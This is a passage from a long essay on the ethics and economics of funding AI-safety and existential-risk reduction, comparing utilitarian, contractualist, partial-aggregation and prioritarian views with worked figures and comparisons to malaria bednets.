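
- the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1% (Jones suggests 0.01);
- the risk itself (1%);
- the value of a person's remaining life, in years of average consumption (180, from a value of about $10 million).

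Multiplying them gives 1.8%. In the full model, most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average across many simulations is above 8%. According to an article in DT Next, one figure for current spending is 0.03% of what Jones thinks could be justified.

The recommended amount falls to zero when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones's baseline assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. Under those assumptions, if the risk is 0.1% rather than 1%, the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so a selfish society should spend nothing. The sceptics' forecast of 0.12% by 2100 would give the same result.

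*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a larger sum, at least 10% of consumption every year, when the probability of catastrophe is about 1%. But it assumes that the payments would remove the danger completely, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Counting future generations

If only present people count, a war that kills 99% of humanity is almost as bad as one that kills everybody. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future lives, as David Thorstad recounts in *High risk, low reward*. Utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being, including that of people who might never exist, have to agree if those future lives would be good.

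The number of future lives could be enormous. Greaves and MacAskill estimate it by multiplying how long civilisation might last by how many people it could support. Some of their scenarios include digital minds (conscious AI systems).

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, no digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
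| Solar System, no digital minds | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way, no digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of lives, 10¹⁸ as a low estimate and 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, as the lowest. The main estimate doesn't require much confidence that humanity will settle space. A 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would alone contribute 10³² expected lives.

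For AI, they use a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century and estimate that $1 billion would reduce that chance by a hundredth, which is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. Every $100 would then save the equivalent of a trillion lives on the main population estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the lowest. Spent on bednets, $100 would save 0.025 lives.

On the lowest population estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as well as bednets, and it would still do better if the guesses about probability and cost were 1,000 times too optimistic. But AI is also the case with the least evidence, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard data exist on how much AI safety work reduces the risk. For pandemics and asteroids, where they have somewhat better data, the same population estimate favours bednets. Each $100 of government spending would save 0.02 future lives if it went to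 preventing pandemics and 0.00003 if it went to detecting large asteroids.

Shulman and Thornley think the argument would justify policies that are too extreme. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should accept extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might close parks, cut pensions and medical care, and pay people to live in sealed underground colonies from which they could rebuild civilisation. Voters would remove any government that tried this. They therefore advise longtermists to campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to reduce existential risk by almost as much.

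#### Thorstad's objections to the numbers

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that adding is right and that more good lives are better. He objects that the population estimates are far too large.

In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, each century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same chance *r* of extinction in every century. Surviving the present century is then worth *v* ÷ *r* on average, because something else will end humanity sooner or later. At a risk of 20% per century, that is five centuries' worth of value. If an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, it lowers the risk by *f* × *r*, so its value is

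*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of the value of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 1%, because the level of risk cancels out of the calculation. That is a great deal of value, but it isn't astronomical. People who think the world is very dangerous can't also assume that averting one catastrophe secures millions of years.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) applies this to a well-known claim by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each, and concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth 100 million lives. But for humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million.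 Many longtermists estimate this century's risk at 15–20%, which is roughly 100,000 times higher.

Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate falls from 100 trillion future lives to a trillion with a constant risk of 1% per century, and to 40 billion with a risk of 20%. Thorstad adds that fertility is dropping in most of the world, and cites projections that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles a little below two children per woman. On such projections, a large war or famine could prevent 1% to 10% as many future lives as extinction would.

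These corrections remove most of the advantage over bednets. If there are 40 billion future lives to protect, $1 billion of AI safety spending saves 400,000 of them, at $2,500 each. With 30 billion, the cost per life is about $3,300. Both are slightly better than the $4,000 for bednets, but uncertainty about the effect of AI safety spending is far larger than that difference.

#### The replies

Thorstad recognises that the numbers could still be huge if humanity is in a dangerous period that will soon end. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity probably won't survive until the risk falls. *High risk, low reward* finds little reason to expect the risk to fall so far so soon, but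 it sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could make the world safe.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* treats AI as a danger that humanity faces once, during the transition to superintelligence, unlike nuclear war, which threatens every year. A benign superintelligence might also control the other dangers. The author puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. If there is a 5% chance of 100 trillion future lives, the expected number is at least 5 trillion, and spending $1 billion on AI safety does about 200 times as much good as spending it on bednets. The author called the 5% a subjective judgement when asked about it.

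*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* applies the same reasoning to larger numbers. It gives a 10% chance that near-total safety is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else would destroy humanity first. Together these divide the value of preventing extinction by 100, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² people. A commenter pointed out that the argument now requires donors to believe that AI can remove nearly every other danger and that people will then choose to have vast numbers of descendants, which many donors don't believe.

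The replies are right that a constant risk is only one hypothesis, and that someone who maximises expected value has to take the others into account. But then the least likely scenarios decide the answer, because they contain the most people. The same post allows for a small chance of infinitely many happy minds. As another commenter objected, every option then has some chance of producing that outcome, so all of them have infinite expected value and can't be ranked by it.

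### Other ways to improve the distant future

Even someone who accepts the largest estimates might do more good by working on something other than survival. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of governments deciding whether to form a strong world government to stop terrorists with biological weapons. That government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable.

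If a future without this government has value *V* when no existential catastrophe occurs, its expected value is 0.99*V*. With the government, the expected value is 0.95*V*. The government adds 0.01*V* by removing the risk, but its authoritarian rule loses 0.05*V*, so minimising existential risk would mean choosing the worse option.

That policy would be a sound guide if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. Forethought's paper gives reasons to doubt this. A permanent dictator could produce a society of almost any quality, and different groups could divide the resources of space and use them well or badly. The paper recommends work on decisions that may become hard to reverse this century, such as who controls advanced AI and what rights digital minds have. For example, it suggests preventing any one country or company from dominating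 the institutions that govern AI.

The paper doesn't estimate what such work would cost or how often it would succeed, so it can't show that the work does more good per dollar than AI safety work. But it undermines the inference from "the future matters most" to "preventing extinction comes first". It also gives utilitarians a reason to oppose concentrated power, which many critics of the AI industry oppose on grounds of justice.

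### Utilitarian answers to the charge of injustice

#### Money and security matter more to people who have less

Most economists assume that an extra dollar does less for someone the more they already have, which they call diminishing marginal utility. In the formula Jones uses, the benefit of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption. Jones applies the formula to a single average person, but if it is applied to people with different incomes, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who lives on $20,000 a year as to someone who lives on $200,000.

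Robodebt took an average of A$1,970 from about 381,000 people, equivalent to A$30 per Australian. Suppose the victims lived on A$20,000 a year and other Australians on A$50,000. By Jones's formula, the scheme did about 6.4 times as much damage as taking A$30 from everyone. Under the common assumption among economists that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, it did about 2.6 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the victims' poverty. If they had also lived on A$50,000, the scheme would have done only about 4% more damage than the shared loss by Jones's formula.

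A similar argument applies to security. A family with savings can wait out a wrongly stopped payment, while a family without savings may lose its home. The total should include the harm that follows from losing it.

Cost-benefit analysis in money doesn't make these adjustments automatically. As Shulman and Thornley explain, US agencies value a life by what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. The Department of Transportation uses the same figure for everyone, $11.8 million for 2021. But an analyst who used each district's own willingness to pay would count a death in the poor district as a smaller loss, because rich people can pay more. Utilitarians would reject that, because a dollar corresponds to different amounts of well-being in the two districts.

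#### Fear and lost trust belong in the sum

People who know they have a 10% chance of dying may also suffer from fear. If that fear were 1% as bad as dying for each of the roughly 900 survivors in the concentrated failure, it would add the equivalent of 9 deaths, raising the total from 100 to 109. In the spread failure, a 1 in 10,000 risk would probably frighten few people. People who no longer trust a benefits agency may also stop claiming money they need, and others may refuse a vaccine because the same government recommends it.

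This answer depends on people finding out how they were treated. The patients whom the American health-care algorithm ranked too low did not know this, so they felt no fear and lost no trust. The total includes the care they lost, but little for the insult of being treated as less important. Critics would say that the hospital still wronged them.

#### Catastrophes harm the disadvantaged too

Extinction would kill everyone, including the people whom critics of the AI industry want to protect. If a tenth of humanity is very poor, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths among them. This reply has less force in the worked example, where the poor district faces 0.1 expected deaths from the correlated failure and 100 from the concentrated one. Its residents would gain a thousand times as much if the regulator prevented the concentrated failure.

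Lesser catastrophes are more common and often hurt disadvantaged people most. In England, the Office for National Statistics found that the age-adjusted Covid-19 death rate from March to May 2020 was more than twice as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived. One epidemic in one country can't establish a general rule, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern elsewhere. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine that killed 5.5 billion people in expectation. When food runs short, people who already spend most of their income on it are presumably the first to go without. A collapse in share prices, however, would hit the rich first.

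Shulman and Thornley also argue that preventing pandemics as bad as Covid-19 would by itself justify the pandemic measures in their package. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, it is worth spending up to $32 billion a year to cut the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. They don't examine who would benefit. If the English pattern is typical, poor people would gain more than their share, as long as vaccines and protective equipment reach them.

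#### What the answers leave out

In each of these answers, distribution matters only because it changes the total. Once analysts count the fear, the lost trust and the extra value of money to the poor, a utilitarian has no further reason to care who bears a loss. Suppose one policy takes ten units of well-being from a woman with a hard life, and another takes ten units from a woman with an easy life. A utilitarian is indifferent between the policies, while a prioritarian would spare the first woman.

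Critics also argue that comparing totals can give the wrong answer. Robodebt did more harm than good in total, but suppose a cheaper and more accurate scheme had ruined 500 innocent people and saved every other Australian A$200 a year. If the savings added more well-being than the 500 people lost, a utilitarian would have to approve of the scheme, unless another policy could achieve the same savings with less harm.

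## Whether many small risks can outweigh a few grave harms

Some philosophers would refuse to add up the savings from the imagined benefits scheme. Each of the 500 people it ruins can complain of losing a home or a livelihood, while nobody else would lose more than A$200 a year if the government dropped it. Such a complaint is a *claim*, a person's moral demand for help or protection, and its strength depends on what that person stands to lose.

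With AI catastrophes, each person in the larger group usually faces a tiny chance of death rather than a small but certain loss. Philosophers who think small losses can't outweigh a life disagree about whether small chances of death can.

### The case against adding

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives the example of a driverless train heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it by pulling a lever, but that will make all the passengers late. Most people think she should pull the lever, however many passengers there are. But someone who adds up harms, and thinks being late is a ten-millionth as bad as dying, must conclude that she should let the train run the man over if it carries more than ten million passengers.

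Opponents of adding up harms across people appeal to the *separateness of persons*, the fact that each person has only their own life to live. The delays may come to a huge total, but nobody experiences that total, whereas the man on the track would lose his life. Some philosophers also think that even counting the delays is disrespectful to him while his life is at stake.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, around a similar thought. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if one can't justify it to everyone it affects. According to *If contractualism, then AMF*, an essay by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on choosing between charitable causes, Scanlon lets people object only on their own behalf, so five people can't pool their objections into a stronger one. A contractualist therefore relies on *pairwise comparison*, which means comparing each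 person's claim with each competing claim and satisfying the strongest. In Scanlon's example, a technician is suffering painful electric shocks during the World Cup final, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. No viewer would lose anything comparable to what he is suffering, so the rescuer should help him.

Curran's objection is about what people must do, not which outcome is better. She is willing to grant that the world might go better if the train ran the man over, but she still thinks the bystander must stop it. So proving that AI safety work does the most good would not show that a donor ought to fund it, or even that the donor is permitted to.

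### Partial aggregation

If claims never add up, a hospital should save one person from death rather than a million people from paralysis, which few people accept. *Partial aggregation* is the view that claims can add up against a stronger claim, but only if each is close enough to it in strength. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve set out a leading version in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) and defended it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015). It works as follows:

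- Everyone whom an option would help has a claim to it. The claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be.
- A claim is *relevant* if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side.
- The decision-maker ignores irrelevant claims, adds up the relevant ones according to their strength, and chooses the option with the largest sum.

If a claim against paraplegia is half as strong as a claim against death, three cases of paraplegia outweigh one death by 1.5 to 1. A claim against a headache is irrelevant, so even a billion headaches have no weight against the death.

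Voorhoeve decides which smaller harms can be weighed against a grave one by asking how much people may favour themselves. Someone who can either prevent their own paraplegia or save a stranger's life may choose to prevent the paraplegia. It would be wrong to let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 64% thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches never could. Only 4% thought that preventing enough of either could take priority, as a utilitarian would. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve doubts that they are typical even of philosophers.

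An agency that uses partial aggregation to rank risks can still choose between two options, but it may not be able to put all of them in order. Enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, enough broken legs can outweigh those cases, and after a few more steps enough headaches can outweigh the broken legs. But no number of headaches can outweigh the death, so the ranking is circular.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

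Curran applies these ideas to a philanthropist called Arthur. He can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives, or he can fund AI security research that would protect a country of 100 million people. They face a one-in-a-million chance that an AI catastrophe will kill them all within their lifetimes, and his donation would halve that chance.

| | Treatment | AI security research |
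|---|---|---|
| People with a claim | 10 | 100,000,000 |
| Cut in each person's chance of death | nearly 100 percentage points | 0.00005 percentage points |
| Expected lives saved | 10 | 50 |
| Chance of saving anyone | almost certain | 1 in 2 million |

A utilitarian would fund the research. Curran argues that those who oppose adding up harms across people must fund the treatment instead, whether they reject all such aggregation or only some of it, and whether they judge by the risks people face beforehand (ex ante) or by the harms that result (ex post).

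On an ex ante view, a person's claim is the difference the donation makes to their own prospects. A patient's claim is about two million times as strong as a citizen's, so any pairwise comparison favors the patients.

Someone who accepts partial aggregation could add up the citizens' claims if they were relevant. Curran argues that they are not, using a test based on Voorhoeve's idea. A claim counts against a stronger one only if its holder could permissibly refuse to give up what they are claiming in order to meet the stronger claim. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road with poor visibility. If he crosses, there is a very small risk that a car will kill him. Most people would say he must cross, which suggests that a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a large one.

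Judging ex post seems more favourable to the research. If the citizens' risks were independent, treating the patients would leave about 100 citizens dead. Funding the research would leave about 60 people dead, made up of the ten patients and about 50 citizens. Even opponents of aggregation could then choose the research by accepting Scanlon's view that numbers can decide between equally strong claims.

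But the citizens' deaths are correlated, because the catastrophe kills everyone or no one. Curran therefore counts 100 million claims against death and discounts each by 99.99995%, the chance that the research makes no difference. Each discounted claim is far too weak to outweigh a patient's claim in a pairwise comparison.

She thinks these discounted claims are irrelevant too. Her reason is that with independent risks, Arthur could tell the patients that about 50 other people would have died if he had saved them, whereas with a shared risk, he is almost certain that saving them would not have led to anyone's death. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, also denies that contractualists must treat two risks alike just because they have the same expected number of deaths. He argues that only actual people can have complaints, so victims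 who will definitely exist take priority over victims who may never exist.

### How the answer changes with the numbers

The chance of an AI catastrophe may be far higher than one in a million. The median researcher in the 2023 survey put it at 5%. Curran replies that the strength of a claim depends on how much the donation changes the risk, not on the initial risk. If Arthur's donation cut the risk from 5% to 4.99995%, each citizen's claim would be as weak as before. She expects most work on the far future to produce tiny reductions like this, because nobody can steer the distant future with much confidence. She allows exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, and accepts that people who face a high risk might deserve extra weight because they are badly off.

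This is a sound way to measure a claim, but it doesn't show that every reduction in AI risk is tiny. Curran's example concerns people alive now, and developers have more control over the next ten years than over the next ten thousand. A programme that cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would give each person a claim 20,000 times as strong as in her example. The table compares this with some estimates discussed earlier. The rows for $1 billion assume that the money removes a hundredth of the risk and that a catastrophe would kill everyone.

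| Programme | Cut in each person's risk | Strength of each claim (Arthur's donation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's donation | 1 in 2 million | 1 |
| $1 billion for AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |
| $1 billion for AI safety, if the risk is 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1,200 |
| A cut of one percentage point | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |

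Few people would condemn a bystander for refusing to jump into a river to save a stranger's life if the chance of drowning was 1 in 100. By Curran's test, claims to be spared a 1 in 100 risk of death therefore seem relevant. If 100 million people had such claims, together they would count for as much as a million lives, compared with the patients' ten. Judgements about a 1 in 2,000 risk will probably differ, and Curran gives no threshold.

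Someone who rejects all aggregation would still treat the patients, because each of their claims is about 100 times as strong. Someone persuaded by Curran's point about what Arthur could say might do the same, because a programme that cuts a shared risk by one percentage point has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Her two tests of relevance agree about Arthur's donation but can give different answers here. The appeal to what Arthur can expect is less convincing for large reductions, because it would also count against a treaty that cut the chance of human extinction from 15% to 5%, which would make no difference nine times out of ten.

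### Malaria nets and the size of the decision

A Rethink Priorities essay reaches a conclusion similar to Curran's about where to give money. The "AMF" in the essay's title is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bednets. The essay imagines Amy, who has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people who each have a 1% chance. Removing the risk to the 200 would save two lives in expectation, while removing Amy's would save half a life. An ex ante contractualist would probably still help Amy, because her claim is 50 times as strong as anyone else's.

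For the same reason, Rethink Priorities argues, contractualists should generally prefer providing bednets to preventing extinction. Future people have especially weak claims because any particular one of them will probably never exist. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety would take priority if AI were likely enough to kill people now alive and donors could reduce that risk enough, but doubts that most people hold such views.

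Contractualists also wouldn't automatically put the victims of unjust AI systems first. In another of the essay's examples, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger from an agonising death. The essay concludes that he should save the stranger, even though he has wronged Ann. By the same reasoning, a donor might have to fund bednets before an audit of hiring software.

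#### One donor or a whole government

The comparison with bednets depends heavily on who is spending the money. If delivering a net costs $5 and saving a life costs $4,000, 800 nets prevent one death, so each net cuts its user's risk of death by about 1 in 800. Shulman and Thornley's package would cut each person's risk by about 1 in 1,600. A government comparing the two would find that the people helped by each have claims of similar strength.

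A donor with $4,000 could pay for only a hundred-millionth of the package. If the benefits are proportional to spending, that would cut each person's risk by about 1 in 160 billion, while spending the $4,000 on nets would still cut each user's risk by 1 in 800. So the claims in favour of the package look fairly strong when one government pays for it and extremely weak when 100 million donors pay $4,000 each, even though the total cost and the expected number of lives saved are the same. Utilitarians don't have this problem, because they add up the benefits, and the total doesn't depend on how the spending is divided.

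In a companion chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran considers whether contractualists should judge whole programmes instead. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing a city of 10 million people. A government can either protect the city, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, or treat one dying patient, Donald. Her earlier argument favours treating Donald, but she agrees that this is hard to accept.

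A programme of many such measures can be easier to justify ex post than any one of them. Suppose each measure has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 100,000 people, and costs as much as saving one life for certain. Any one measure will almost certainly save nobody. But the chance that at least one of 5,000 measures succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, so a government that funds them all can reasonably expect to save at least 100,000 people, rather than the 5,000 it could have saved for certain with the same money.

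Curran doubts that this helps with AI catastrophes, because a programme would need too many measures. If each had the same 1 in 2 million chance of success as Arthur's donation, it would take about 10 million of them for a 99.3% chance of success. She also sees problems with the defence itself. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worth having, but claims discounted by 30% would still lose a pairwise comparison with the claim of someone facing certain death. A useless measure could also be approved just because it belonged to a successful programme.

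Her other defence of disaster planning may apply to some AI risks. Earthquake-resistant buildings are unlikely to save a life in any one year only because earthquakes are rare. They work reliably when an earthquake comes, so the chance that they will eventually save lives rises with time. Similarly, a safeguard that reliably stopped a chatbot from helping people make pathogens would do nothing in most years but would work when someone sought that help. The defence applies less well to research on controlling superintelligent AI, because nobody yet knows which methods would work.

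### Identified and statistical victims

The ex ante view has an advantage when people take a small risk for their own benefit. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a vaccine that protects 100 million children from a serious but nonfatal disease but gives each a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a side effect, so about 100 will die. Someone who judges ex post seems forced to forbid the vaccine, because each death is worse than any case of the disease. Johann Frick, who defends an ex ante form of contractualism, can approve of it because vaccination is a good bet for every child.

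An ex ante contractualist might approve of the benefits scheme that ruins 500 people. If its errors could affect any of 25 million Australians, each would face a 1 in 50,000 chance of ruin in return for A$200 a year, and many might accept that risk. But if its errors fell on the same kinds of people as Robodebt's, those people would face a much higher risk, while people with steady salaries would get the savings at almost no risk.

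The view is much less attractive when the choice is between helping one group or another. Francis imagines a lottery that will kill 800 of 8 million New Yorkers, chosen at random. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Ted is an *identified* victim, while the 800 are *statistical* victims, because nobody can say in advance who they will be. Each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so an ex ante contractualist who treats such small claims as irrelevant has to save Ted and let 800 people die, which Francis thinks is clearly wrong.

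This is also a problem for the contractualist argument for bednets. With $1 million, a donor could pay for one named patient's life-saving operation or buy 200,000 nets and prevent about 250 deaths. The patient's claim is about 800 times as strong as any net user's. The reasoning that ranks nets above AI safety would therefore rank the patient above the nets, unless a 1 in 800 chance of death is serious enough that many such risks together can be weighed against one certain death.

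According to Francis, Frick answers that claims are only part of morality, and that reasons to improve people's well-being can also decide the case in favour of the 800. Francis replies that this second set of reasons still requires a way to add up deaths without letting headaches outweigh a death. Anyone who can explain how to do that already has a theory of partial aggregation under risk and no longer needs the ex ante claims. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, also concludes that ex ante contractualism may not be a complete ethics of risk, though it fits many intuitions about whether to save the most people or those most at risk.

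Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting a claim for objective chance but not for ignorance. Before Robodebt began, many people's past earnings and the faulty formula had already determined whether they would get a false debt, although an official could have said that any given claimant had only some chance of getting one. On Steuwer's view, the claims of those who would get one were at full strength, even though nobody had yet worked out who they were. This view is harder to apply to misaligned AI, because nobody knows how much of the risk is chance and how much is ignorance about systems that already exist.

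### Francis's case for counting small risks

Francis accepts partial aggregation and argues that it sometimes requires preventing a small risk of mass death instead of a few certain deaths. Suppose that, without help, 100 Texans will certainly die and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 8 million New Yorkers will die. A rescuer can either remove the risk to the New Yorkers or save the Texans.

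Francis starts from the lottery. If the rescuer should save the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, then each New Yorker's claim must be relevant to Ted's, even though it concerns only a 1 in 10,000 risk. Francis then replaces the lottery with a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone in the city dies, which leaves each person's risk unchanged. He argues that the relevance and strength of one person's claim can't depend on whether it can be satisfied together with other people's. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore still be relevant, and they outweigh the Texans' claims by 800 expected deaths to 100. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the AI research.

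Curran and Francis disagree about whether correlation between people's risks matters. Curran thinks it does because it changes what Arthur can expect to achieve, and so what he can say to the patients. Francis thinks that if a citizen's claim grows stronger because other people's risks are independent of hers, we are no longer assessing claims one person at a time.

But treating a tiny risk of death as seriously as death itself might seem to rule out almost everything people do. Curran raises this objection to a proposal to decide which claims are relevant before discounting them for probability. She imagines a new flight path that would shorten many journeys but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. If his claim is as serious as a claim against certain death, no amount of convenience could justify the flights.

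Francis avoids this by measuring the strength of a claim in two ways. He looks at the worst harm the person might suffer to decide whether the claim may be counted, and multiplies the harm by its probability to decide whether the claim excludes weaker ones. The islander's claim counts, but it is too weak to exclude the passengers' claims to a shorter flight.

The drawback is that migraines can outweigh a death. Suppose a rescuer can prevent either the death of one randomly chosen Californian or a migraine for every Texan. Each Californian's risk is tiny, so no Californian's claim is strong enough to exclude the migraines from consideration, and Francis would prevent the migraines if there were enough of them. He argues that people already accept something similar. He roughly estimates that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems causes 100 to 330 deaths a year, assuming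 that pollution is proportional to spending, yet few people think that manufacturers must stop making them.

Harry's road also creates a difficulty for Francis. If people ought to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to save a stranger, it seems odd that they also have a claim against that risk. But even if one person ought to accept it, millions of people together may not have to. Perhaps one New Yorker should run the risk to save a Texan. If all 8 million New Yorkers have to run it independently to save the same 100 Texans, about 800 New Yorkers will die.

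Curran ends her article by doubting that any moral theory can consistently both require the bystander to stop the train and permit people to work on catastrophic risks. Francis's view does both, at least in these cases. Whether that makes it the better view depends largely on whether one can accept preventing migraines instead of a random death.

### Which of the three failures comes first

In the worked example, each failure carries 100 expected deaths and a regulator can prevent only one.

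| View | Failure to prevent |
|---|---|
| Ex ante, with no aggregation | concentrated |
| Ex ante, with partial aggregation and small risks irrelevant | concentrated |
| Ex post, as Curran counts claims | concentrated or spread, with correlated last |
| Francis's view | three-way tie |
| Frick's combination of claims and well-being | probably concentrated |

Before the outcome is known, each resident of the district has a 1 in 10 chance of death and a claim 1,000 times as strong as anyone's in the other two cases. If different people's claims cannot be added together, the regulator should prevent the concentrated failure even if the spread failure would cause 10,000 expected deaths, because each person's risk from the spread failure would be only 1 in 100. The spread failure would take priority only if it would cause more than 100,000 expected deaths.

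Ex post, the concentrated and spread failures tie, since each kills about 100 people. The correlated failure might kill a million people, but each person's claim against it is heavily discounted. Unless those claims are added together, it ranks below a failure that is certain to kill just one person.

Francis counts all the claims as relevant, since every person might die, and calculates 100 expected deaths in each case. His view therefore agrees with utilitarianism here, but the two differ when the competing harms are trivial. If the regulator could either save one identified person from certain death or prevent a headache for everyone in a large enough population, a utilitarian would prevent the headaches, while Francis would save the person.

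None of these verdicts depends on the district's poverty. Voorhoeve does count a claim as stronger when its holder would otherwise be worse off, but pairwise comparison of risks alone would favour the 1,000 residents just as much if they were all millionaires. Critics who think the regulator should protect the residents because they are poor need a further principle.

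## Giving priority to the worse off

The further principle may be prioritarianism. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, credits Derek Parfit with the seminal defence of this view. Economists have since turned it into formulas for judging policies that reduce the risk of death. Using these formulas often protects poor people better than using a utilitarian sum, but they don't always rank the poor district first. Nick Bostrom has also used prioritarianism to argue for building superintelligence sooner.

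### The formula

Let wᵢ be person i's well-being over a whole life. Utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of wᵢ over everyone. Prioritarians rank them by

Σᵢ g(wᵢ),

where g is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Increasing" means that extra well-being for anyone raises the sum. "Concave" means that the curve flattens as it rises, so each further unit adds less than the one before.

The square root is one such function. Suppose Ana's life contains 25 units of well-being and Ben's contains 100. Taking 9 units from Ana lowers the square root of her well-being from 5 to 4, while taking 9 from Ben lowers his only from 10 to about 9.54, so a prioritarian would much rather Ben lost them.

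Giving priority to the worse off differs from the view that money does more good for the poor, which utilitarians already accept. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home, so a hundred-dollar bill would do them as much good as it would do a poor person. A prioritarian would still give the bill to the poor person.

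Prioritarians also don't object to inequality as such. If Ben lost 75 units and Ana gained nothing, they would be equal, and many egalitarians would call that better in at least one respect. Under the prioritarian formula, the change is only a loss, and the sum falls from 15 to 10. The weight on Ana's well-being depends only on her own level, so it would be the same if everyone else were as badly off as she is.

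How much priority the worse off get depends on how sharply g curves. Adler uses a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1−γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or the logarithm of w when γ = 1.

A larger γ gives more priority to the worse off. Setting γ to 0 gives the utilitarian sum, and setting it to 0.5 ranks outcomes the same way as the square root. As an illustration, Adler imagines taking a dollar from someone in the richest fifth of Americans, with $134,840 a year, and giving it to someone in the middle fifth, with $41,349, but losing part of it on the way. A utilitarian would approve if at least 31 cents arrived. The minimum falls to 23 cents with γ = 1, 18 cents with γ = 2, and a tenth of a cent with γ = 20. Choosing γ is a moral decision, so no data can show which value is correct.

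### Enough small benefits can still outweigh a grave harm

Prioritarians add up benefits after weighting them, so enough small gains to better-off people can outweigh a large loss to someone worse off. If Ana loses all 25 of her units, the weighted sum falls by 5. One extra unit for someone at Ben's level raises it by about 0.05, so 101 people like Ben gaining one unit each would outweigh her loss. A utilitarian would need only 26 such people. If each person gained only a hundredth of a unit, the prioritarian would need 10,001.

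A more sharply curved g raises these numbers. But as long as each small benefit adds something and Ana's loss is finite, enough benefits will outweigh it. (With γ of 1 or more, a fall to exactly zero counts as infinitely bad, so anyone using those functions has to choose the zero point carefully.) A prioritarian would demand larger savings than a utilitarian before approving the benefits scheme that ruins 500 people, but would approve it in a populous enough country. Someone who thinks no number of late passengers could justify letting the train run over the man needs a different view, such as partial aggregation.

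### Prospects or results

When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian has to decide whether to apply g before or after averaging over them. The *ex ante* form works out each person's expected well-being and applies g to that. The *ex post* form applies g to how the person fares in each outcome and then takes the average:

- ex ante: Σᵢ g(expected value of wᵢ)
- ex post: Σᵢ expected value of g(wᵢ)

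Take the three failures again. Let a person who lives have a well-being of 1 and a person who dies have 0, and let g be the square root. Judged ex ante, the losses are:

- Concentrated: 1,000 × (1 − √0.9) ≈ 51.3.
- Spread: 1,000,000 × (1 − √0.9999) ≈ 50.0.
- Correlated: also about 50.0, since everyone has the same prospects as in the spread case.

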